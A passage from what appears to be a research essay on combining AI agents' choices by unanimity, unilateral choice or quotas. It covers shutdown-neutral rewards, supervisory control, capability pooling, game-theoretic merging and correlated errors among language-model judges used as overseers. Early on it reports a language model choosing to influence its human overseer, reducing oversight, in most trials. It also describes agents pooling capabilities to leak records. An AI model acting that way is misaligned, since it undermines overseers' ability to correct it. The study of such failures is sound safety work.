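where c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, the multiplier in the third round is 0.9 if the agent chose the same length in both earlier rounds, 1 if it did so once, and about 1.11 if it never did. Varying the length pays, but an agent with no memory can do this only by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible given the length.

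They tested the reward on simple agents in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on new grids. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice descriptions of similar games. They measured usefulness as the share of coins an agent collected out of those available for its chosen length. Their neutrality measure is 0 if an agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time.

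| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The new reward therefore made the agents far more neutral without making them less useful. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the grid agents became more useful because random choice kept them from overfitting to the training grids. The language model's task was much easier, since every test question had the same five kinds of answer as the training questions, but the test questions used larger coin values.

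A test on 100 further prompts was closer to the real problem. The language model could either influence a human overseer, which gave a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, or leave oversight intact, which earned more for any given length. It chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time with the ordinary reward and 47% of the time with the new one. The drop is large, but an agent that compared the actions separately for each length, as Thornley's theory requires, would never have influenced the overseer, and 47% is close to the rate expected from choosing between the two actions at random. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents that choose at random between lengths also learn to ignore the probability of shutdown when every action leaves several lengths possible.

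## Merging plans, and members that control different actions

Most agents act more than once, so a designer who merges them must decide whether to merge whole plans or single steps. To merge whole plans, the designer takes the intersection or union of the sets of plans that the members accept. To merge step by step, the designer takes the intersection or union of the next actions that the members accept, lets the merged agent act, and repeats. A stepwise union can produce plans that no member would accept, and a stepwise intersection can leave the merged agent stuck halfway through a task.

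### Whole plans and single steps

Suppose a patient needs one full dose of a drug each day. Member M plans to give it in the morning, and member N plans to give it in the evening. A unilateral coalition that merges whole plans accepts only these two plans. If it merges step by step, it may give a dose in the morning, because M would, or withhold it, because N would. It has the same two options in the evening. The patient could therefore get a double dose or no drug, although neither member would choose either outcome.

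The problem arises because M and N follow fixed timetables regardless of what has already happened. Suppose instead that each member accepts an action only if one of its plans begins with everything the agent has done so far, followed by that action. After a morning dose, M accepts only withholding the evening dose, and N accepts nothing, because its plan doesn't begin with a morning dose. For plans of finite length, merging step by step in this way gives exactly the union of the members' plans, because whichever member accepts the final action must have the whole sequence among its plans. The agent can't get stuck partway, because the member that accepted the latest action has a plan that continues from there.

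A member might also replan, looking for the best way forward even when the agent has departed from all of its original plans. If M and N both aim for one dose a day, each will give an evening dose if there was none in the morning and withhold it otherwise. Replanning prevents the double dose as long as each member knows what the agent has done and counts it towards the day's total. A member that judges only the future can still go wrong. If two members each allow $100 of spending from now on, instead of $100 in total, one may accept a second $100 after the other has spent the first. Replanning also doesn't help members with opposed aims. In the earlier example, the speed-maximiser and the safety-maximiser moved the agent from b to a and then to s, though both knew where it was at every step.

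Intersections have a different problem. Suppose a task takes two steps. Member A accepts the plans (x, p) and (y, q), and member B accepts (x, r) and (y, q). If they merge whole plans, their unanimous coalition accepts only (y, q). If they merge step by step, both x and y are acceptable to both members as first actions. If the tie-break picks x, A then accepts only p and B accepts only r, so the agent has no second action that both accept. Both members accept any plan the agent completes, but it may get stuck before completing one.

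Getting stuck halfway can be worse than disagreeing at the start. If x means taking a hospital's records offline, and p and r are two ways of moving them to a new system, doing nothing is a harmless fallback before x but not after it. The designer can avoid this by removing any action that doesn't begin a plan the members share. In the example, this removes x and leaves the plan of y followed by q.

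With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, far too many to list. Control engineers can find dead ends without listing every plan.

### Supervisors that block each other

Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), model a factory or a computer network as a source of events, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down. A supervisor observes the events so far and decides which events to allow next. Some sequences of events count as completed tasks. A supervised system is nonblocking if every sequence it can produce can be extended to complete a task.

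When two supervisors work together in this model, an event can occur only if both allow it. They therefore form a unanimous coalition that merges step by step. Two nonblocking supervisors can block each other, just as A and B do after x. Ramadge and Wonham prove that the pair is nonblocking exactly when the sets of tasks that each supervisor lets the system complete, K₁ and K₂, are nonconflicting:

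pr(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pr(K₁) ∩ pr(K₂)

Here pr(K) is the set of all beginnings of sequences in K, including the complete sequences. The condition requires any beginning common to K₁ and K₂ to begin a sequence that belongs to both. A and B violate it because x begins a plan of each but doesn't begin any plan they share.

Some events, such as breakdowns, are outside the supervisors' control. Suppose both members accept the plan (x, p), but a machine may break down after x. If it did, one member would repair it and the other would replace it, so they would disagree despite sharing a plan. When such events are possible, each option should be a policy that includes a response to every event, not just a fixed list of actions.

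Ramadge and Wonham call a set of sequences controllable if no uncontrollable event can take the system outside the beginnings of those sequences. The union of two controllable sets is always controllable, but their intersection may not be, as the breakdown shows, unless the sets are nonconflicting. Any set of shared plans still contains a largest controllable subset, though it may be empty. An algorithm can find this subset by repeatedly removing sequences that an uncontrollable event could interrupt. If the models of the system and the desired behaviour have m and n states, the algorithm needs at most mn rounds.

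Dividing the work between supervisors can make a design much simpler. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two machines put parts into a buffer and another takes them out. The buffer must never overflow, no machine may try to take a part from it when it is empty, and repairs must happen in a certain order. A single supervisor enforcing all these requirements has 96 states and 302 transitions. A few small supervisors, each enforcing one requirement, together produce the same behaviour. Wonham and Ramadge, in *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, likewise start from a set of legal behaviours that is the intersection of separate restrictions. A unanimous coalition with one member for each requirement is well suited to such problems.

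However, testing separate supervisors for conflict can take a lot of computation, because the number of joint states can grow exponentially with the number of members. Ten members with ten states each could have up to 10 billion joint states. If the supervisors conflict, a designer can add the coordinating filters described in Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune's *Modular Supervisory Control with Equivalence-Based Conflict Resolution*, which sets out requirements for these filters and shows that supervisors combined with suitable ones are safe and nonblocking. A designer can also rank the supervisors and suspend the lower-ranked one during a conflict, but that member then loses its veto just when it objects.

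Quota rules can also work step by step. *Decision fusion and supervisor synthesis in decentralized discrete-event systems* describes supervisors that keep a system within its legal behaviour under any rule that allows an event when at least k of the n supervisors allow it. These supervisors are built to work together, so the result doesn't show that a quota is safe for members trained separately.

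Members may also be unable to observe everything that has happened, so the designer must decide how to count a member that can't determine whether an action is acceptable. Yoo and Lafortune compared a conjunctive rule, which requires every supervisor's consent, with a disjunctive rule, which requires only one supervisor's consent. An unsure supervisor consents under the conjunctive rule, leaving better-informed supervisors to object, and refuses under the disjunctive rule.

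Ritsuka and Rudie also consider a rule under which supervisors may answer yes, no or "don't know". At least one supervisor must give a definite answer every time, and no two may contradict each other. The conjunctive rule solves every problem that this rule solves, because counting "don't know" as yes gives the same results. The conjunctive rule also solves some problems that this one can't. In the earlier example with the histories a, b, ab and bb, neither supervisor can be sure that yes is right after b, yet unanimity still gives the right answer.

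The conjunctive rule's weakness is that it counts uncertainty as consent, so the unanimous coalition will allow a dangerous action if every member is unsure about it.

### Sets of near-optimal actions

Some systems let someone else make the final choice at each step. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) studies policies that give a set of acceptable actions for every state. In the paper's main application, a program suggests several treatments and a doctor chooses one. The value of such a policy is the expected total reward if the user always makes the worst choice it allows. A policy is ε-optimal if this value is at least 1 − ε times the best possible value from every starting state.

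Removing actions from a policy can never lower its worst-case value, so if at least one member is ε-optimal, the intersection of the members' acceptable actions in each state is also ε-optimal, provided that it is never empty. Adding actions can lower the worst-case value, so the union may not be ε-optimal even if every member is.

For example, suppose an agent makes two decisions and can earn up to 50 points from each. The designer tolerates a loss of 5%, so the total must be at least 95. Two members both accept the best action at each decision. The first also accepts an action worth 46 at the first decision, so its worst-case total is 96. The second also accepts an action worth 48 at the second decision, so its worst-case total is 98. Their union allows both inferior actions, for a total of 94, because each member uses the same tolerance at a different decision and the losses add up.

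Milani Fard and Pineau avoid this with a stricter test. An action passes if its expected immediate reward, plus 1 − ε times the best expected future value, is at least 1 − ε times the best value from the current state. In the example, every action must then earn at least 47.5 points, so any mixture of acceptable actions earns at least 95. Whether an action passes doesn't depend on which other actions a policy allows, so unions of policies that pass also pass. However, the test rejects some harmless choices, such as a first action worth 46 when the agent is certain to choose the best action next.

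In Milani Fard and Pineau's web navigation experiment, people who received hints based on such policies did better than people or computers working alone. But the largest ε-optimal policies are hard to find. The running time of both of their algorithms grows exponentially, though they consider the search practical for a few hundred state-action pairs.

### Pooling capabilities

A step-by-step union can also combine members' abilities. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send messages outside the company, while another can send messages but can't read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but their union can read them and then send them out.

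Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such cases with rules that state which capabilities together produce others. A set of capabilities is safe if repeatedly applying the rules never produces a forbidden one. In Spera's smallest example, u₁ and u₂ together produce the forbidden capability f, but neither does so alone, so {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe while their union is unsafe. This can't happen if every rule needs only one capability, because one of the original sets could then produce anything forbidden that the union produces.

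If a merged agent has only the capabilities that all members share, one safe member is enough to make it safe, because every subset of a safe set is safe. Spera also shows that a pool of capabilities is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that would become safe if any one capability were removed. If the rules are known, one can check a particular pool by adding everything the rules produce until nothing new appears, which takes time proportional to the size of the list of rules.

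Spera's unions combine what agents can do, whereas a unilateral coalition combines what they would choose. If the coalition merges whole plans and each member has been judged on everything the merged agent can do, the coalition leaks the records only if some member accepts a plan that leaks them. But testing agents separately may not show whether an agent is unwilling to leak the records or just unable to. An agent that has never leaked them only because it couldn't read them may be willing to send them once another agent has read them. A designer should therefore test each member with the pooled capabilities, including in situations that the other members' actions could bring about.

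Spera says that logicians already know the phenomenon from systems of rules with several premises, and that security researchers have long studied how attackers combine privileges. The paper's contribution is to apply it to AI agents that use tools. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% involved at least one capability that required several others at once. So such combinations are common, but the figure doesn't show how many are dangerous.

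The paper's author works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on the methods. The paper wrongly claims that new capabilities always bring diminishing returns. In its own smallest example, starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each add one capability alone but add three together. This mistake undermines the paper's guarantee for a method of choosing which capabilities to acquire, but not its result about pooling.

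### Members that control different actions

So far, every member has judged everything the merged agent does. Sometimes each member controls only part of a joint action, as when one robot steers a vehicle and another controls its speed. In *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*, Nardo merges such members with an operation called the Nash sum.

Let one player choose from A and the other from B. A game g assigns a payoff g(a, b) to every joint action (a, b). If the other player chooses b, the first player's task is the function g(·, b), which gives the payoff of each option in A. If the players' optimisers are ψ and φ, their Nash sum is

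(ψ ⊕ φ)(g) = {(a, b) : a ∈ ψ(g(·, b)) and b ∈ φ(g(a, ·))}

A joint action by two players is in the Nash sum if each player accepts its own part given the other's. When both players maximise utility, the joint actions in the Nash sum are the ordinary Nash equilibria. With more players, each must accept its own part given all the others.

Let E₁(g) be the set of joint actions in which player 1 accepts its own part, and define E₂(g) in the same way for player 2. E₁ and E₂ are both optimisers whose options are joint actions. The Nash sum is their unanimous coalition, so it accepts the intersection of E₁(g) and E₂(g), which can be empty even if each player always accepts something.

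This happens in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins otherwise. Player 1 accepts its part only in (heads, heads) and (tails, tails), and player 2 accepts its part only in the other two joint actions, so no joint action is accepted by both. If the players can also randomise, and care about their average winnings, it is an equilibrium for each to show heads with probability one half.

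In the prisoner's dilemma, one joint action survives, but it isn't a good one:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Player 1 accepts its part | Player 2 accepts its part | In the Nash sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | (2, 2) | no | no | no |
| Cooperate | Defect | (0, 3) | no | yes | no |
| Defect | Cooperate | (3, 0) | yes | no | no |
| Defect | Defect | (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes |

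Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each would do even better by defecting while the other cooperates. Even the union of E₁ and E₂ leaves out mutual cooperation, because neither player accepts cooperating.

The Nash sum excludes mutual cooperation because each player compares only its own options while holding the other's choice fixed. If the players instead judge whole joint actions, and each accepts any that gives it at least as much as mutual defection, their unanimous coalition accepts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Unanimity alone therefore doesn't rule out cooperation, and a designer who controls both parts of a machine can avoid the Nash sum's result by having the members judge joint actions.

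Making the players more lenient also helps, but only because the Nash sum becomes less informative. If each player accepts any action that scores within 1 point of its best response, all four joint actions survive, while with any smaller tolerance only mutual defection survives.

Nardo also sketches a variant for players that are copies of each other. Each assumes that if it changed its own choice, the other would make the same change. Each then compares 2 points for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so both cooperate. Nardo calls this part speculative, and one of its examples doesn't work as stated. It pairs a satisficer that reasons this way with an ordinary maximiser, and assumes that the two will almost certainly make the same choice. Nardo concludes that the satisficer cooperates and the maximiser defects. A reader pointed out that the assumption rules this out, which leaves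 no solution.

A player in a Nash sum has less power to veto outcomes than a member of an ordinary unanimous coalition. Suppose two robots are carrying a tank of acid, and it will fall if either lets go. A robot that never lets go still won't do so in the Nash sum, but it can't prevent the other from letting go. If it must always accept at least one of its own options, it has to accept one even when the other robot lets go and the tank will fall whatever it does. It could instead accept none of them in that case, which would keep the accident out of the Nash sum. The designer would then need a fallback if no other joint action was left.

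Testing a Nash sum is also harder than testing either coalition. If every member judges options only by their payoffs, both coalitions treat options with the same payoffs alike, but a Nash sum may not. In Nardo's example, two children, Angelica and Tommy, each have a cookie, and they keep one each if both stay awake or both sleep. If only Angelica is awake, she steals Tommy's cookie, and if only Tommy is awake, he gets them both into trouble. Both staying awake is an equilibrium, because neither child gains by going to sleep. Both sleeping has the same payoffs but is not an equilibrium, because Angelica gains by waking up. A tester who records only payoffs could miss this difference.

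### A coalition in one player's seat

A player in a game may itself be a coalition. Let Z be a non-empty collection of optimisers that could take player 1's seat, and let φ be player 2's optimiser. Then

(⋂Z) ⊕ φ = ⋂ {ψ ⊕ φ : ψ ∈ Z}

(⋃Z) ⊕ φ = ⋃ {ψ ⊕ φ : ψ ∈ Z}

With a unanimous coalition in the seat, the equilibria are therefore exactly those that would be equilibria with each member there on its own. With a unilateral coalition, they are those that would be equilibria with at least one member there on its own.

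To prove the result for the unanimous coalition, take any joint action (a, b). It is an equilibrium exactly when every ψ in Z accepts a in the task g(·, b) and φ accepts b in the task g(a, ·). The condition on φ doesn't depend on ψ, so both conditions hold exactly when (a, b) is in ψ ⊕ φ for every ψ in Z. Replacing "every" with "some" proves the result for the unilateral coalition. The same argument works with more players, because the other players' conditions don't depend on ψ either.

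For example, player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma could be a coalition of a maximiser and a rulebook that permits only cooperation, with a maximiser as player 2. If the maximiser alone were player 1, the only equilibrium would be mutual defection. If the rulebook alone were player 1, player 1 would cooperate and player 2 would defect. The unilateral coalition therefore has both equilibria, and the unanimous coalition has none.

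A veto in one seat can remove equilibria but never create them, whereas optimising under a constraint can create them. For example, if cooperating is the only option player 1 is permitted to choose, player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. This joint action is not an equilibrium between two unconstrained maximisers. A designer who constrains one player should therefore check how the other players will respond.

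Unions and intersections behave differently when coalitions fill more than one seat. Suppose each of several members supplies an optimiser for every seat. If the coalitions are unanimous, a joint action is an equilibrium exactly when every member's optimisers accept their parts of it. The set of equilibria is therefore the intersection of the members' own sets of equilibria.

When each seat holds a unilateral coalition, the equilibria also include those between optimisers from different members. With five members and three seats, only five of the 125 combinations take all three optimisers from the same member. The double dose comes from mixing members in this way. If one seat controls the morning dose and the other the evening dose, the patient gets two doses when M's optimiser decides the morning and N's decides the evening. The designer can prevent this by finding M's and N's equilibria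 separately and then taking their union.

The tie-break must then choose a whole joint action. If it chooses each seat's part separately, it may take the morning dose from one plan and the evening dose from the other.

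## How often each rule errs when members are fallible

The previous sections took each member's choice set as given. Often, though, an option is in fact good or bad, and members accept the options they judge to be good. If members can misjudge, the merged agent can accept a bad option or reject a good one. Unanimity makes the first mistake rare and the second common, and unilateral choice does the opposite.

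### Independent members

If n members each accept an option independently with probability p, the probability that all of them accept it is pⁿ. The probability that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. p is different for good and bad options.

If each of three members independently accepts 90% of good options and 10% of bad ones, the unanimous coalition accepts 0.9³ = 72.9% of good options and 0.1³ = 0.1% of bad ones. The unilateral coalition accepts 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% of good options and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of bad ones. Majority rule accepts 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of good options and 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.8% of bad ones.

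| Rule | Good accepted, 3 members | Bad accepted, 3 members | Good accepted, 9 members | Bad accepted, 9 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 72.9% | 0.1% | 38.7% | 1 in a billion |
| Majority | 97.2% | 2.8% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Unilateral | 99.9% | 27.1% | almost 100% | 61.3% |

Under majority rule, adding members reduces both kinds of mistake, as Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 predicts for independent members who are right more often than not. Under unanimity and unilateral choice, adding members reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

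### Choosing a rule by its costs

Let b be the share of options that are bad, C the cost of accepting a bad option and L the cost of rejecting a good one. The expected cost per option is

bC × (probability of accepting a bad option) + (1 − b)L × (probability of rejecting a good one)

The best rule depends only on the ratio t = bC / (1 − b)L. With three members, switching from majority rule to unanimity lowers the probability of accepting a bad option by 2.7 percentage points and raises the probability of rejecting a good one by 24.3 points. Unanimity is therefore better than majority rule only if t is above 24.3/2.7 = 9. The other limits on t come from similar comparisons.

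| Value of t | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 1/729 | Accept everything |
| 1/729 to 1/9 | Unilateral choice |
| 1/9 to 9 | Majority rule |
| 9 to 729 | Unanimity |
| Above 729 | Accept nothing |

For example, if 1% of options are bad and accepting one does 1,000 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, t is about 10 and unanimity does slightly less harm on average than majority rule. If accepting a bad option does only 100 times as much harm, t is about 1, and majority rule does about a fifth as much harm on average as either of the other two rules.

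Larger groups have less reason to insist on unanimity. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an option is good by 9, and each rejection divides them by 9. If eight of nine members accept an option, the nine judgements together multiply the odds by 9⁷, or about 4.8 million. Letting the ninth member block it is worthwhile only if t exceeds that.

This calculation counts every rejected good option as a loss, but an agent that needs only one good option can often reject several without harm. Suppose there are 100 options, of which ten are good. The unanimous coalition accepts about seven of the good ones, and the probability that it accepts none of them is about 2 in a million. It also accepts 0.09 bad options on average, which is about 1% of everything it accepts. Bad options make up about 21% of what majority rule accepts and 71% of what the unilateral coalition accepts. Unanimity is therefore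 much more attractive when good options are plentiful than when there is only one, which the unanimous coalition would reject 27% of the time.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared the two rules in this way in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which studies organisations whose evaluators sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a junior evaluator accepts it and a senior one then agrees. In a polyarchy, a project that one evaluator rejects can go to another, and one acceptance is enough. With two evaluators who each have the error rates above, the hierarchy accepts 81% of good projects and 1% of bad ones, while the polyarchy accepts 99% of good projects and 19% of bad ones.

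Sah and Stiglitz also considered evaluators who can adjust their standards, and found that a polyarchy's evaluators should be stricter than a hierarchy's. The same applies to merged optimisers, since a member that works well alone is usually too strict for a unanimous coalition and too lenient for a unilateral one. For a unanimous coalition of three to accept 90% of good options, each member has to accept about 96.5% of them.

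If members evaluate an option in turn, they can stop at the first rejection under unanimity and at the first acceptance under unilateral choice. With three members, a bad option needs 1.11 evaluations on average under unanimity and 2.71 under unilateral choice. These figures are reversed for good options. If most options are bad, unanimity is therefore safer and also needs fewer evaluations.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees and worked out their best size and level of consensus. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually inefficient. The nine-member example suggests why, since a quota between one and nine is best over a very wide range of costs.

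### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies similar reasoning to people who share a concern for the common good. Each could launch an initiative alone, as a country could if it decided to cool the climate artificially. If each relies on their own judgement of whether the initiative is worthwhile, it will go ahead more often than is best. The person who launches it is likely to be the one who most overestimated its value.

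In the simplest model, each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has a 16% chance of acting. The chance that at least one agent acts is 58% with five agents and 82% with ten.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less than their estimates, and the agents can do so by requiring a higher estimate before they act. If each of the five requires an estimate above about 0.83, the chance that any of them launches the harmful initiative falls back to 16%. They would still launch an initiative with a true value of +1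 about 98% of the time, compared with 84% for one agent acting on any positive estimate. Five agents who can each act alone therefore do better with the higher threshold than a single agent does with a threshold of zero. The calculation depends on the errors being independent and on the agents knowing roughly how large the errors are.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the excess. They suggest agents could do this by sharing their evidence and deliberating, by each correcting for the fact that whoever acts is probably too optimistic, or by deferring to a group decision even when they disagree with it. The principle also covers agents who can each block an initiative, because by the same reasoning they can be expected to block too many good ones.

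The post *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support discouraging unilateral action, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit this. Many changes that people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the prevailing view.

History is an imperfect test of the model, though. People who act alone often risk their careers or their freedom, so they may already act only when their estimate is well above zero, and they may not share the aims of those who oppose them. Nothing comparable deters a program from accepting an option that it rates just above zero, so a merger of programs with a common aim fits the model better. The objection has more force against deferring to the group, because deferring preserves any mistake that most members share.

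### Members that make the same mistakes

Suppose the three members form a single shared judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. Each member still accepts 90% of good options and 10% of bad ones. The unanimous coalition then accepts a bad option with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 5%, compared with 0.1% when the members always judge independently.

| Rule | Good accepted, independent | Bad accepted, independent | Good accepted, half shared | Bad accepted, half shared |
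|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 72.9% | 0.1% | 81.5% | 5.1% |
| Majority | 97.2% | 2.8% | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Unilateral | 99.9% | 27.1% | 95.0% | 18.6% |

Shared judgements make the three rules more alike. The unilateral coalition accepts fewer bad options, because its members have fewer separate chances to go wrong. Shared judgements also prevent the unanimous coalition from accepting fewer than 5% of bad options, however many members the designer adds.

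Unanimity still has a lower expected loss than majority rule once t reaches 9, but accepting nothing now has a lower expected loss than unanimity once t reaches about 16, rather than 729. A designer who wrongly assumes that members err independently may therefore rely on unanimous acceptance in high-stakes cases where the agent shouldn't act at all.

The members' errors in this example have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. This pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often all three members are wrong together. With the same individual error rates and the same correlation, any two members both accept a bad option 5.5% of the time, but the rate for all three can be between 1% and 5.5%. It is lowest when most shared errors involve only two members. A designer therefore has to measure how often a unanimous coalition accepts bad options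 directly, by testing it on options known to be bad.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, which runs several programs written from the same specification and takes a vote on their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

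Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that there would have been only about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as if it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification. They cautioned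 that their result came from one small problem and didn't mean that N-version programming never works.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs drew a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

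Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of the improvement came from outvoting a few very bad programs, the worst of which failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because a majority vote corrects one member's mistake only when the other two members avoid it.

Designers of critical systems want evidence of independence at much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't provide it. In the example with nine independent members, the unanimous coalition accepts one bad option in a billion. To confirm that rate directly, a designer would have to test about three billion bad options and see none accepted. A designer who has tested only a few thousand can't distinguish that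 coalition from one that accepts one bad option in 10,000.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models learn from similar data by similar methods, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with a third by chance. It was 42% across 349 models on another leaderboard with more answer choices per question, compared with 13% by chance. Models matched more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their makers and architectures differed.

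Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market that works like a unilateral coalition, since an applicant gets an interview if at least one firm offers one. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when the firms used language models to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap may not all be error. Still, it shows that 20 models can give an option far fewer than 20 independent chances.

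In a yes-or-no judgement there is only one wrong answer, so the important question is how often two members are wrong about the same option. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. For yes-or-no answers without probabilities, their measure is

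(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5, the same as for the members above that share half their judgements. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

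Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. A grader like this with a veto is least likely to block the options that a similar model is most likely to propose by mistake.

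Researchers have since tested whole panels of models acting as judges. They often summarise the results as a number of effective votes, which for a panel of n judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. If ρ stays the same, adding judges can't raise the number of effective votes above 1/ρ.

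Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected number below one. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and the test deliberately included items that divide people, so some of these errors are debatable. Unanimous verdicts were still much more reliable than the majority vote over all the items, which was right 72% of the time, but the unanimous items were probably easier.

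Newer and stronger models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56. If their errors were independent, two such judges would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs, but a correlation of 0.56 raises this to nearly 5%. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlation between the strongest models. Ten judges built from smaller, openly available models were less accurate but shared fewer errors.

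*SynthAVE* (2026), an e-commerce study, used 21 judges, many of which were the same model with different prompts. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, smaller models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
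| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The number of effective votes is a useful warning, but it doesn't give the error rate of any particular rule. Hossain and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. It also doesn't show how often a unanimous coalition is wrong, because it depends only on pairs of judges.

It is also unclear how much panels gain over their best member. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any single judge. Kohli's panel did no better than its best judge on one dataset and worse on two others. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

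Choosing members for their differences helps more than adding similar ones. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges provided only about two effective votes. They then took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their errors were considerably more varied.

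Weaker members also add their own mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of smaller ones. A mixed panel of 11 had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strongest models. Under unanimity, a weak member whose errors differ from the others' can block bad options that they miss, but it will also reject many good ones.

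### Members that vote strategically

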